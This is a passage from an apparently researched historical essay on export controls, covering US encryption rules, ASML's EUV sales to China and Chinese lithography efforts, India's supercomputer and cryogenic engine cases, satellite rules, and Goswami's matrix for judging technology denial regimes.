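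The Clinton administration looked for a way to allow strong encryption that it could still read. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper system, which used an 80-bit cipher but left copies of the keys with federal agencies. Few customers wanted it. In 1996 the administration moved most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which usually treated exporters more leniently. But it moved the licensing staff too, and at first it let companies export 56-bit products freely only if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. It dropped that condition in 1998, but by then many customers wanted 128-bit keys.

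Software companies lobbied Congress to remove the controls, arguing that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. In 1999 a bill to do so passed all five House committees that had to consider it. Vice President Al Gore, who wanted Silicon Valley's support in his campaign for president, announced that September that the administration would relax the rules itself. Diffie and Landau note that this let the government keep its authority over exports, which a new law might have reduced.

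The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could export widely sold products with keys of any length after a single government review. They still needed a licence to sell many other products to foreign governments. The European Union then removed its controls on trade among its members and close partners, and in July the United States stopped requiring licences for exports to those countries.

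Diffie and Landau credit lobbying, the growth of the internet, and open-source software, which programmers around the world write and share. Foreign programmers could add encryption to an American open-source operating system that was exported without it. The US military also wanted to buy more commercial software, but companies had little reason to build in strong security that they could not sell abroad.

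### The 1999 survey of foreign products

Industry's best evidence came from a 1999 survey by Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. They posted requests for information online, searched trade publications and company websites, and updated an earlier database.

| What the survey counted outside the United States | Number |
|---|---|
| Encryption products in December 1997 | 656 |
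| Encryption products in May 1999 | 805 |
| Countries making them in 1999 | 35 |
| Companies making or distributing them | 512 |
| Products using ciphers stronger than DES | at least 167 |

Britain made the most products, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products to be as good as American ones on average. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the research, but that funding could hardly account for hundreds of named products.

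The count does not measure how many people used these products. Many were specialised tools, while most people depended on whatever security came with their browser or office software. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption. The two agencies had an interest in this result, as the software companies had in theirs, but the findings are compatible, because a determined buyer could find strong encryption abroad even though it did not come with the programs most people used.

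### Whether the controls failed or caused a delay

James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, counts encryption controls among those that backfired. He says foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the government lifted the restrictions, and that the Americans then outcompeted them. He gives no sales figures, but there was at least one clear case, the German company Brokat. It started out by selling German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and went on to win half of the European internet banking market.

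The National Research Council concluded, partly from talks with senior officials, that a main purpose of the controls was to delay the spread of strong cryptography. Intelligence officials already accepted that interception would become harder in the long run. The fact that anyone could copy PGP does not show that the controls failed at this. The council judged that the controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption worldwide, because American companies dominated the software market and foreign ones had not filled the gap.

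It is hard to tell how much of this delay came from the controls and how much from a lack of interest. Inman later recalled that "there was no demand" for encryption outside governments, even when good systems were available. Americans used little encryption too, but the export rules had also weakened products in the United States, so low use there does not show that the controls made no difference. The National Research Council thought the controls and the lack of interest probably both contributed.

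The delay caused by the controls was most likely in software such as browsers. In the summer of 1995 a French researcher broke the 40-bit encryption that Netscape used for orders from its online shop. Exporters could not freely sell such software with much longer keys until January 2000, so a foreign customer who wanted strong encryption in an American browser waited up to four and a half years. Customers who bought an add-on from a company like Brokat waited less. The controls did not delay major powers, which designed their own ciphers.

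Diffie and Landau conclude that the policy worked for forty of its fifty years, even though Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, had opposed the government's restrictions. For much of that time, however, there was hardly any commercial demand to hold back. The controls faced a harder test in the 1990s, and they probably gave the NSA a few more years of easy access to ordinary commercial traffic.

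That benefit came with weaker protection for companies and private users against criminals and foreign spies. After the theft of design data for the American F-35 fighter, Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he were making the decision again, he would be more interested in how quickly strong encryption could reach the people who needed it.

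## Chipmaking, industry consortia and pressure on allies from the 1980s

In the 1980s, American officials worried about the chip industry in Japan, an ally and fellow member of CoCom. By 1986 Japanese firms held the largest share of the market for DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory. Export controls were no help against a country that already made the chips, so the US government turned to trade agreements, objections to foreign takeovers and subsidised research.

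### Japan as a rival in memory chips

American officials had come to see lost sales as a security problem. According to Phenomenal World, they reasoned that companies that dominated consumer markets would spend their profits on research, and the armed forces would benefit from the results. A Japanese firm that took over the memory market therefore also took money that might have paid for future American technology.

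The US-Japan semiconductor agreement of 1986 was meant to protect that income. Japan agreed to open more of its home market to foreign chips and to stop its firms from selling chips abroad at unfairly low prices.

Fujitsu, a Japanese computer maker, then tried to buy Fairchild Semiconductor. Fairchild was one of two American companies that pioneered the printing of circuits with light in the late 1950s, according to VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024). It already had a foreign owner, the French-controlled Schlumberger, but American officials objected to a Japanese one on security grounds. Fujitsu dropped the purchase in 1987, although no one had formally forbidden it. The next year Congress passed the Exon-Florio Amendment, which gave the government legal power to block such purchases. The law named no country, but the Reagan administration used it against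 Japanese firms.

Also in 1987, American chip makers formed SEMATECH, a research consortium that the Defense Department helped fund. It was meant to improve manufacturing methods and keep American suppliers of chipmaking equipment in business.

By the late 1990s Intel was the world's largest producer of microprocessors, as Physics Today noted, but this is weak evidence that the 1986 agreement worked, because the quarrel with Japan had mainly concerned memory. American companies did much worse in lithography machines, which print the circuits, and SEMATECH did not keep that business in American hands. Schacht and McLoughlin (1998), in *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*, put the American suppliers' share of the world market below 10 per cent, while the Japanese company Nikon had half.

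### How EUV lithography works

VerWey compares lithography to developing a photograph. Light passes through a mask that carries the circuit pattern and falls on a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. Chipmakers repeat this dozens of times to build up a chip layer by layer.

Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. The best machines of the older type use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth as long.

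EUV light is very hard to produce and steer. Lasers inside the machine hit 50,000 tiny drops of molten tin every second, turning them into a hot plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb it, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off almost flawless mirrors instead of passing through lenses. A finished machine weighs about 180 tonnes, costs more than $200 million and contains about 100,000 parts. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker, and it reportedly builds only about 15 per cent of each machine itself.

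### The consortium of 1997

Early work on EUV met with skepticism in Japan and America. When Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented his first results in 1986, his audience doubted that he had made an image. That year AT&T's Bell Laboratories asked the US government to support similar work, and the reviewers replied that chips would never need such small features.

American national laboratories took up the idea in the late 1980s as part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme. When budget cuts threatened the work, the chip industry offered to pay for it. Intel, Motorola and AMD formed a company called EUV LLC, which signed an agreement with the Livermore, Sandia and Berkeley laboratories in March 1997. The company promised $250 million over three years, enough to fund all of the research, according to Semiconductor Digest's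 *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997). The partners later extended the programme to six years (Gwyn and Wurm, *EUV LLC*, 2008).

The consortium's members made chips, so they still needed a company to build the machines, and Intel wanted to bring in both Nikon and ASML. In a letter reported by the American Institute of Physics, four members of Congress protested that this would give foreign firms "serious and unprecedented access" to national defence laboratories. Critics feared that Nikon would take home technology funded by American taxpayers and use it to drive the remaining American lithography companies out of business. Supporters replied that the consortium was now paying for the research and was entitled to choose the best toolmaker. They also thought export controls and the legal preference for manufacturing in the United States gave enough protection.

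ASML joined in June 1999 on conditions that included doing some of the work in the United States and buying American components (Photonics Online, *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team*, 1999). Nikon did not join. The congressional letter had objected to both firms, but ASML was probably easier to accept because Nikon was the market leader and came from Japan, which had alarmed Washington in the 1980s.

Nikon was already studying EUV in Japan, so its exclusion kept it from seeing the laboratories' results but not from pursuing the idea. It never brought an EUV machine to market. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) stresses a different reason for ASML's success. ASML kept going through well over a decade of expensive development, which, according to the paper, it could afford only because Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC invested in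 it. The consortium gave ASML valuable research, but ASML might well have beaten Nikon without an American ban.

American institutions spent decades and hundreds of millions of dollars on EUV research, as the essay *How ASML Got EUV* points out, but no American company ended up making the machines. The machines did contain important American parts, such as the light sources from Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013. These parts later helped the US government claim a say over where ASML could sell.

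### How Washington stopped the first sale to China

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Reuters reconstructed what followed, mostly from anonymous sources, in *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (January 2020).

American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. The rules at the time could require an American licence if American components made up more than 25 per cent of a product's value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and reportedly found that it was below that level.

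The United States therefore had to persuade the Dutch. Its officials held at least four rounds of talks with them, including meetings at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. During a visit to the Netherlands in June 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. Rutte received an intelligence report on what might happen if China acquired the technology when he visited the White House on 18 July.

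ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not issue another in the eight weeks when it would normally have considered a renewal. The intelligence report cannot be the reason ASML had not shipped the machine by June, but it may have helped to prevent a renewal. The Dutch government never gave a reason, saying only that such decisions were its own. But it had approved the sale before the American campaign and did not renew the licence afterwards, so the pressure was very probably decisive.

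### From EUV to older machines

Washington then asked for further restrictions. In 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding with the United States, whose terms they did not publish, and introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment. The Dutch controls covered some of ASML's DUV machines. Japan's participation mattered because Nikon and Canon also make lithography machines and other Japanese firms supply much of the equipment used alongside them.

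Limits on new sales did not affect the machines that Chinese factories already had. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive equipment they had sold before the controls. The Dutch government did not impose a full ban. According to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*, it took over the licensing of two older DUV models from Washington that September. Until then, American officials had decided whether a Dutch company could export Dutch-built machines, a power they had lacked in 2019.

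US pressure on the Netherlands continued after the change of president in January 2025. Dick Schoof, then Dutch prime minister, said that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and that he expected the same from Donald Trump (Bloomberg Government's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025)). In April 2026 the chairman of the House China committee urged the State Department to curb further sales of DUV tools, some of which ASML planned to ship that autumn (Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026)).

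The same month, members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on DUV machines, including a ban on servicing, and would otherwise let the United States enforce them alone through the foreign direct product rule. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but that without ASML's maintenance the share of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. More than 300 of ASML's machines operate in China.

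ASML's finance chief said that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. That would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion a year, based on 2025 sales of €32.7 billion.

In November 2026 the Dutch government called the bill's reach beyond American territory "unacceptable". Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop it. If it passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU, according to Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026). In early December Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" (People's Daily Online, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). Both articles come from Chinese state media, which have an interest in quarrels between Western allies, but the Dutch objections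 match those reported in the European press.

### Why quiet pressure worked in 2019

ASML's lack of competitors helped Washington a great deal. When Washington wanted CoCom's members to withhold a machine, they could often point to a French or Japanese firm already selling it. In 2019 SMIC could not buy an EUV machine from anyone else, so one Dutch decision was enough to keep it from getting one.

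The American parts probably mattered less at that stage, because they had failed the 25 per cent test. They gave Washington more leverage once it tightened its rules. By November 2019 the Commerce Department was considering a lower threshold for some cases. The MATCH Act contains a threat to use the foreign direct product rule against ASML if the Dutch refuse to cooperate.

Letting a licence expire also suited the Dutch government, which did not have to announce anything or openly accuse China. China protested when the government published its controls in 2023. The concession also cost fairly little, since ASML expected its Chinese sales to rise in 2020 even without the EUV machine.

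By contrast, the MATCH Act is a public ultimatum, and the Dutch government has answered it publicly. Complying would also mean giving up much more than one sale, so the Dutch might have resisted even a private American request. The Dutch government says that it prefers case-by-case licensing and that controls work best when allies agree to them voluntarily.

### What China can make without EUV

The best DUV machines put a layer of very pure water between the lens and the wafer, which focuses the light more finely. Chipmakers can print even finer lines with these "immersion" machines by exposing the same layer several times, with each exposure printing only some of the lines. Low and colleagues explain that this works down to the chip generation known as 7 nanometres. The extra steps raise costs and the chance of error, which is why SMIC cannot match TSMC's prices even with good DUV machines,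 according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*.

TSMC began producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and has since reached 2 nanometres. In 2026, China's most advanced process was still 7 nanometres. SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips, and Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, is reportedly preparing to make them too (TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts "Chinese ASML" by 2030* (2026)).

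Even this level depends on foreign machines. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. SMEE, a state-backed company founded in 2002 to build Chinese versions, completed a 90-nanometre prototype in 2011 but never sold it commercially. A Chinese semiconductor executive said in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared" to switch on a domestic machine in its factory.

That began to change in July 2026. Potkin reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* that Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company in Shanghai, had started production and planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. It had delivered the first five within days of that report, and chip factories were testing them at 28 nanometres, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). ASML makes about 130 a year, according to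 James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). JP Morgan analysts cautioned that building a few machines is far from building ones that can process thousands of wafers reliably.

### China's attempt to build an EUV machine

Early in 2025 a secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine. A team of former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built it by reverse-engineering ASML's design, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). China had begun an aggressive campaign to recruit chip experts from abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000.

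The builders took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. About a hundred recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while cameras film their desks. The prototype nearly fills a factory floor and can produce EUV light. It had not made a working chip by December 2025, mainly because the team could not get mirrors as good as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

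In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a separate EUV light source and said that 90 per cent of its components were Chinese. Its output was 15 watts, according to Li's *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026), far below what a commercial machine needs. The company promised to bring it to market in three to five years.

Such announcements deserve some suspicion. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes that Chinese local governments, universities and firms can win funding and promotion by exaggerating their progress. Ahn Jin-ho, a Korean specialist in EUV, suggested that Beijing also hopes to convince the United States that US restrictions are pointless (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). The Shenzhen prototype is more credible because people with knowledge of the secret project described its failures as well as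 its successes.

### Estimates of the remaining gap

| Who made the estimate | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christophe Fouquet, head of ASML (Tom's Hardware) | 2024 | The EUV ban will leave China 10 to 15 years behind |
| Chinese government target (Reuters) | 2025 | Working chips from the EUV prototype by 2028 |
| People close to the Shenzhen project (Reuters) | 2025 | 2030 is more realistic |
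| Kwon Seok-joon, Korean engineering professor (TrendForce) | March 2026 | A "Chinese ASML" could emerge within a decade |
| Low and colleagues | June 2026 | Large-scale commercial use of Chinese EUV in the late 2030s, and of DUV machines good enough for 7 nanometres in the mid-2030s |
| The bank UBS (TNW) | 2026 | No viable EUV machine within a decade, but volume production of immersion DUV in two to five years |
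| Korean experts (Jo) | October 2026 | A viable EUV machine unlikely within a decade |

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. A prototype could produce a few working chips in 2030 even if commercial production doesn't start until the late 2030s. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but nobody used the technology to make commercial chips until 2019.

Low and colleagues base their EUV forecast on ASML's history. They take 12 to 14 years as the time from a comparable prototype to large-scale use and add it to the date of the Chinese one:

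2025 + 12 = 2037

2025 + 14 = 2039

The answer depends heavily on which ASML machine is comparable. Counting from ASML's 2001 prototype gives a wait of 18 years, until 2043. UBS used patents to judge that China is about where ASML was in 2004, fifteen years before mass production, which suggests a date of about 2041.

All these dates assume that China will move at ASML's pace. It could be faster, because it has poached experienced staff, has far more state money and knows which approaches failed. ASML, for example, spent time on xenon before settling on tin for its light source. China could also be slower, because ASML could rely on the world's best suppliers and chipmakers, while Chinese firms have barely begun work on some of the special chemicals that EUV requires. The late 2030s is a reasonable central guess, but the actual date could be much earlier or later.

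The forecasts for DUV are further apart. UBS counts immersion machines of any quality, while Low and colleagues count only those that can make 7-nanometre chips on a large scale. Aishengna's deliveries support UBS's forecast, but machines still in testing at 28 nanometres are little evidence of when China will reach 7. If UBS is right, the Dutch licences on older DUV machines will lose much of their value by about 2031, even though China will still lack EUV.

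### How much of the wait the controls caused

The delay is easier to estimate here than in most earlier cases, because there is good evidence of what would have happened without the pressure. A Chinese customer wanted an EUV machine and ASML had a licence to deliver it, so the machine would probably have arrived in 2019 or soon after. By December 2026 China still had no EUV machine from ASML and no known machine of its own that could make chips with EUV. American pressure had delayed its access to a working EUV machine by about seven years so far. The delay in mass-producing advanced chips is shorter, since SMIC would have needed several years and many more machines to learn the process.

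It is less clear how the controls have affected China's ability to build its own machines, and they may even have helped it. Chinese chipmakers use ASML's machines whenever they can, because these produce more usable chips and work faster. If ASML had been free to sell, SMIC would have had little reason to test a cruder Chinese model, and the government would have felt less urgency about funding one. The recruiting campaign abroad began the year the licence lapsed. But Reuters' sources said the restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years, and a ban on parts makes it harder to copy a machine. China was already trying to build lithography machines in 2002, so the controls did not start the effort, but they brought it customers and money that it had lacked.

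## Supercomputers, rocket engines and satellites from 1987

Three decades before the restrictions on ASML helped Chinese toolmakers, India's computer designers benefited from an American refusal in much the same way.

### The Cray sale and India's PARAM

In the 1980s India asked to buy the XMP-24, a two-processor supercomputer made by the American company Cray Research, to study the monsoon. The US government thought it too advanced for a country that had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and had close ties to the Soviet Union. In October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited the United States, India settled for the one-processor XMP-14, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The deal was worth $20 million. The Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987) records that a minister told parliament the following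 month that the smaller machine used the same processor as the XMP-24 and met India's needs.

The machine came with strict conditions. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram) says it stayed under direct American security at a Delhi weather centre until 1994. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) cites an Indian newspaper report that Indian engineers could not get access to it for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and missiles.

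For a second sale, Cray built a $10 million supercomputer around 1990 for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The Bush administration spent two years arguing over how to keep it from being used for weapons work, and India pulled out of the deal in December 1992. By then the technology was so old that Cray could not find another buyer.

India decided in 1987 to build its own supercomputer. Patnaik, in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, attributes the decision partly to delays in getting a Cray and partly to a firm belief that Indian engineers could do it. In August 1988 the government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), with about $12 million for three years.

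C-DAC linked many cheap processors and divided each problem among them, a method called parallel processing. It did not try to copy the Cray, which relied on one or a few very fast processors. C-DAC had a 64-processor prototype in about two years, and in August 1991 it delivered the 256-processor PARAM 8000 on time and within budget. It imported the chips and developed everything else itself.

The usual measure of a supercomputer's speed was the megaflop, a million arithmetic operations per second. *CRI Cray X-MP*, a history page from NCAR, an American atmospheric research centre, gives a peak of 941 megaflops for a four-processor model of the same series, or about 235 per processor. TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers, lists a test result for a two-processor model.

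| Machine | Theoretical peak (megaflops) | Measured speed (megaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| XMP-14, which India could buy | about 235 | – |
| XMP-24, which it could not | about 470 | 430 on a standard test |
| PARAM 8000 | about 1,000 | 100–200 in real applications |

PARAM's theoretical peak speed was twice that of the Cray that Washington had refused to sell, but in real use it ran at less than half the speed that Cray reached on the test. The Cray would probably have run ordinary programs more slowly than the test, so the true difference was probably smaller, but PARAM may not have matched even the XMP-14. Auerbach reported in 1993 that the latest PARAM was 28 times more powerful than the Cray India had agreed to buy. If that figure compares theoretical peaks, it also overstates PARAM's advantage in real use.

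India would probably have had an XMP-24 by the end of the 1980s, so the refusal delayed its use of a computer that fast by at least two or three years. But the refusal also gave India a reason to learn to build supercomputers, which it might otherwise have done later or not at all. The United States restricted the finished machine but left processors fairly easy to buy. When C-DAC found its first processors too weak in 1992, it switched to a faster one from Intel.

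GAO (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, found that India's computers still lagged well behind American, Japanese and European ones. Gary Milhollin, who ran an American group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, had argued that the policy was right even if India could build something weaker, and the performance figures support his argument. But GAO also noted that personal computers are good enough to design a simple nuclear weapon. Refusing the XMP-24 could have slowed India's work on more advanced weapons, but it was unlikely to keep India from a basic one.

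A Cray official complained that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American firms. C-DAC's PARAM cost about $350,000, while a basic Cray cost $10 million. But according to *Fray over Cray*, C-DAC had sold only 30 of its machines by 1996, four of them abroad. In 1998 GAO found that subsidiaries of American companies still dominated sales outside the United States. Cray lost some business in India because of the policy, but the policy did not create a serious rival in the world market.

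### Russian rocket engines for India

While C-DAC was finishing PARAM, the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) was trying to buy a cryogenic rocket engine. Cryogenic engines burn hydrogen and oxygen, which stay liquid only below −253°C and −183°C. The engines get more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines. ISRO needed one to put two-tonne communications satellites into high orbits.

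In January 1991 the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell India's space agency, ISRO, two rocket stages with cryogenic engines, along with the technology to make more. The deal broke the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal 1987 agreement among the United States and six allies to restrict exports of large rockets and their parts. According to Frontline, an Indian news magazine, American officials worried more about the technology than the engines. Nobody uses cryogenic engines in ballistic missiles, but knowing how to combine rocket stages helps in building long-range ones.

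The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) reports that S. Chandrashekhar, who worked in ISRO's launch vehicle office, considered American sanctions inevitable and doubted that the Soviet Union could withstand the pressure, but his colleagues did not listen. In May 1992 the United States imposed a two-year ban on licensed exports to ISRO and Glavkosmos, imports from them and government contracts with them. According to the State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992), every MTCR member objected to the deal.

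Russia, which had inherited the contract, gave way in 1993 after the United States made it a better offer. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Build Space Station* reported that the United States pledged $400 million over four years for Russian services and allowed Russia to launch more Western satellites. In return, Russia promised not to sell missile technology to developing countries for military use. It then renegotiated the contract with India, which got seven finished stages but no help in making its own.

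Despite the pressure, India flew a rocket with a cryogenic engine in April 2001, using a Russian stage. Building its own engine took much longer. The first Indian one failed in flight in April 2010, and the first success came in January 2014. The United States had flown its first cryogenic engine in 1963, according to The Hindu. Most of the 51-year gap between the two countries' first successes predates the sanctions.

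How much of the last two decades was delay depends on how quickly ISRO would have mastered the engine with Russian help. ISRO had estimated that it would need about 15 years alone and six with imported technology. Six years from the 1991 contract would have been 1997, which suggests a delay of

2014 − 1997 = 17 years.

This estimate is probably too high, because ISRO's forecasts tended to be optimistic. When the transfer fell through, its chairman promised an Indian engine by 1997 anyway, while his engineers privately expected to need at least ten years. According to The Space Review, countries usually take eight to ten years to master the technology. If ISRO had needed ten years even with Russian help, it would have had its engine in 2001, and the delay would be 13 years.

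Some of the remaining wait had domestic causes. ISRO was late in building its test facilities, which would have slowed it even with Russian engineers. The Deccan Chronicle's *How scandal curbs hit cryogenic engine project* describes how the project also suffered when the police falsely accused Nambi Narayanan, a leading propulsion engineer, of spying. ISRO also had less reason to hurry because it had seven Russian stages to use first. Lack of money was probably not the main problem, since FlightGlobal reported in 1995 that almost half of India's space budget was going to the new rocket. Allowing for these causes, American pressure may have accounted for roughly ten of the twenty years.

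India's own choices before the sanctions also mattered. In the mid-1970s a French company offered ISRO its cryogenic technology for 10 million rupees, but ISRO declined because it wanted its engineers to concentrate on another engine. A decade later the French price was a thousand times higher. ISRO also began designing its own engine, the C12, but abandoned it after signing the Soviet contract. Frontline's *Russian route* (2014) explains that the C12 used a fairly simple cycle to drive its fuel pumps, while the Russian engine used a more efficient but much more complicated one. ISRO spent years reproducing the Russian design from partial information, then returned to the simpler cycle for its next, larger engine.

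Pakistan had a similar experience with the centrifuge plans that Khan stole. If ISRO had never counted on Soviet help and had kept working on the C12 from 1990, it would have had an engine in about 2005, by its own estimate of 15 years. The control did more damage because it took effect after India had committed to a foreign design.

The bargain with Russia cost the United States money but also bought useful work for the space station. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space*, a report from the mid-1990s, puts NASA's purchases from Russia at nearly $650 million for 1994 to 1997. Russia's promise covered other countries besides India, so only part of that money paid for stopping the Indian engine deal. The bargain probably had little effect on India's missiles, because India was already testing some that could carry a nuclear warhead.

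### Satellites under arms export rules

The United States let China launch American-made satellites until 1997, though it worried about what the satellite makers were giving away. James Lewis writes in his essay for CEPA that China used the launch business to improve its rockets, but also let dozens of American experts inspect them, which gave the United States useful intelligence.

The United States then placed satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), its export rules for weapons. It blocked all exports of satellites and their parts to China, including European satellites with American components, and imposed burdensome licence conditions on European manufacturers. China lost foreign customers for its launches, but it had flown a cryogenic engine in 1984 and did not depend on American satellites to develop its rockets. Its Long March became one of the world's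 most successful launch vehicles.

American suppliers seem to have suffered more. The European Union subsidised new component makers to replace them, and foreign manufacturers advertised satellites as "ITAR-free". According to Lewis, American space companies lost market share and some smaller suppliers left the business. Issues in Science and Technology reports that William Reinsch, a senior Commerce Department official, warned in 1999 that "a second-class commercial satellite industry means a second-class military satellite industry". The United States eventually moved most commercial satellites back to the less strict dual-use rules.

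Lewis gives no figures for the lost market share, and the rules were not the only possible cause. European firms might have gained market share anyway, especially with subsidies. Lewis himself says that small, cheap imaging satellites let foreign producers compete in that market. The "ITAR-free" advertising is better evidence against the rules. A manufacturer would have little reason to mention the rules unless customers wanted to avoid them, so the advertising shows that they drove some buyers away from American parts, though not how many.

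Sometimes the fear of losing access was enough to make governments build their own technology. The American armed forces run the Global Positioning System (GPS), and other governments worried that the United States might withhold it in a crisis. China, India and the European Union built their own satellite navigation systems, partly for this reason and partly for the industrial benefits and prestige.

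### Chinese supercomputers

China was building supercomputers by the 1990s. GAO described two series, Galaxy and Dawning, both based on American technology. American officials believed they ran at about 2,500 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, the unit that export rules then used). China claimed 13,000 MTOPS for its latest Galaxy, but the officials could not confirm that figure.

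The United States required export licences for computers above certain speed limits. As ordinary chips improved, these limits repeatedly became outdated, and the government raised them in January 1996. By September 1997 American firms had sold China 77 high-performance computers without individual licences. A buyer could also, in theory, import a machine below the limit and add processors later, although officials gave GAO no evidence that any country of concern had done so illegally.

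The Obama administration later tried a narrower approach and refused to let Intel supply processors to several Chinese supercomputing centres. Soon afterwards Sunway TaihuLight, a machine with Chinese processors, took first place in the world ranking. Designing a processor and building a supercomputer around it takes years, so the project must have begun before the refusal and was not a response to it. The ban may have made Chinese centres keener to buy domestic processors, and Intel lost sales. It clearly did not keep China from having one of the world's fastest computers, though the centres that had wanted Intel's chips may have had to wait longer for their own machines.

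### Goswami's matrix

In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, Goswami, an analyst at the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, offers a way to predict which restrictions will work. He sorts them by how much of the supply chain the restricting country controls and how well other suppliers cooperate.

| | Suppliers cooperate | Suppliers do not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **High control of the supply chain** | "Iron Gate": most effective | "Fragile Bloc": moderately effective |
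| **Low control of the supply chain** | "Paper Wall": limited effect | "Hollow Threat": least effective |

The Russian engine fits the matrix well. Few countries could make cryogenic engines, and once Russia also refused, nobody would sell India the technology. The matrix predicts a strong effect in this case, and the delay was the longest of the four.

Satellites also fit, as the opposite case. European firms could replace American parts, and their governments paid them to do it, which made the rules a Hollow Threat for Europe.

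The Cray case is harder to place. Goswami calls the supercomputer controls a Fragile Bloc because they were mostly unilateral, but GAO reports that the United States and Japan, the two main suppliers, had coordinated their supercomputer exports since 1984. That would make the controls an Iron Gate, yet India got around them within four years, at least in part, by building a different kind of computer out of parts that were easy to buy. If the supply chain includes those parts, American control was low and the matrix predicts the result correctly. The classification therefore depends on whether the technology being controlled is the Cray or computing power in general.

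The Intel refusal raises the same difficulty. The United States firmly controlled Intel's processors but not China's ability to design others. Goswami's second matrix addresses this by sorting target countries by their research ability and their access to other partners. It puts India's space programme among the most resilient cases, partly because of Russian help. That help included seven finished rocket stages, but American pressure had removed the technology India most wanted.

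Neither matrix predicts how long a delay will last. India eventually overcame both restrictions, but it went ten years without an engine and only two or three without a faster computer. Goswami also used several of these cases to build the matrices, so their fit is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about a new case would be. A country's position in the table can also change. In 1991 India had a willing supplier in Moscow, but less than three years later Washington had bought that supplier's cooperation.

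## Genomics from 1989, from shared data to restricted machines

In 1989, an American official threatened to limit Japan's access to data on human DNA. Genomics is the study of all of an organism's DNA. Anyone can copy its results once they are public, but producing them takes machines that only a few companies make.

### What a DNA sequencer does

DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, usually written A, C, G and T. The human genome, a complete set of human DNA, has about three billion of these letters. A sequencer is a machine that works out their order. In the most common method, technicians break the DNA into short fragments and fix them to a surface, where chemicals make many copies of each. The machine adds letters one at a time, each type glowing in a different colour, and photographs the surface after each step. Software then works out how the fragments fit together.

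A government can restrict the machines, the chemicals used up in every run, the biological samples, the data, or the sale of companies that own the technology. Data are the hardest to restrict. Chemicals give a supplier more lasting influence than machines do, because a laboratory has to keep buying them.

### Watson's threat to Japan

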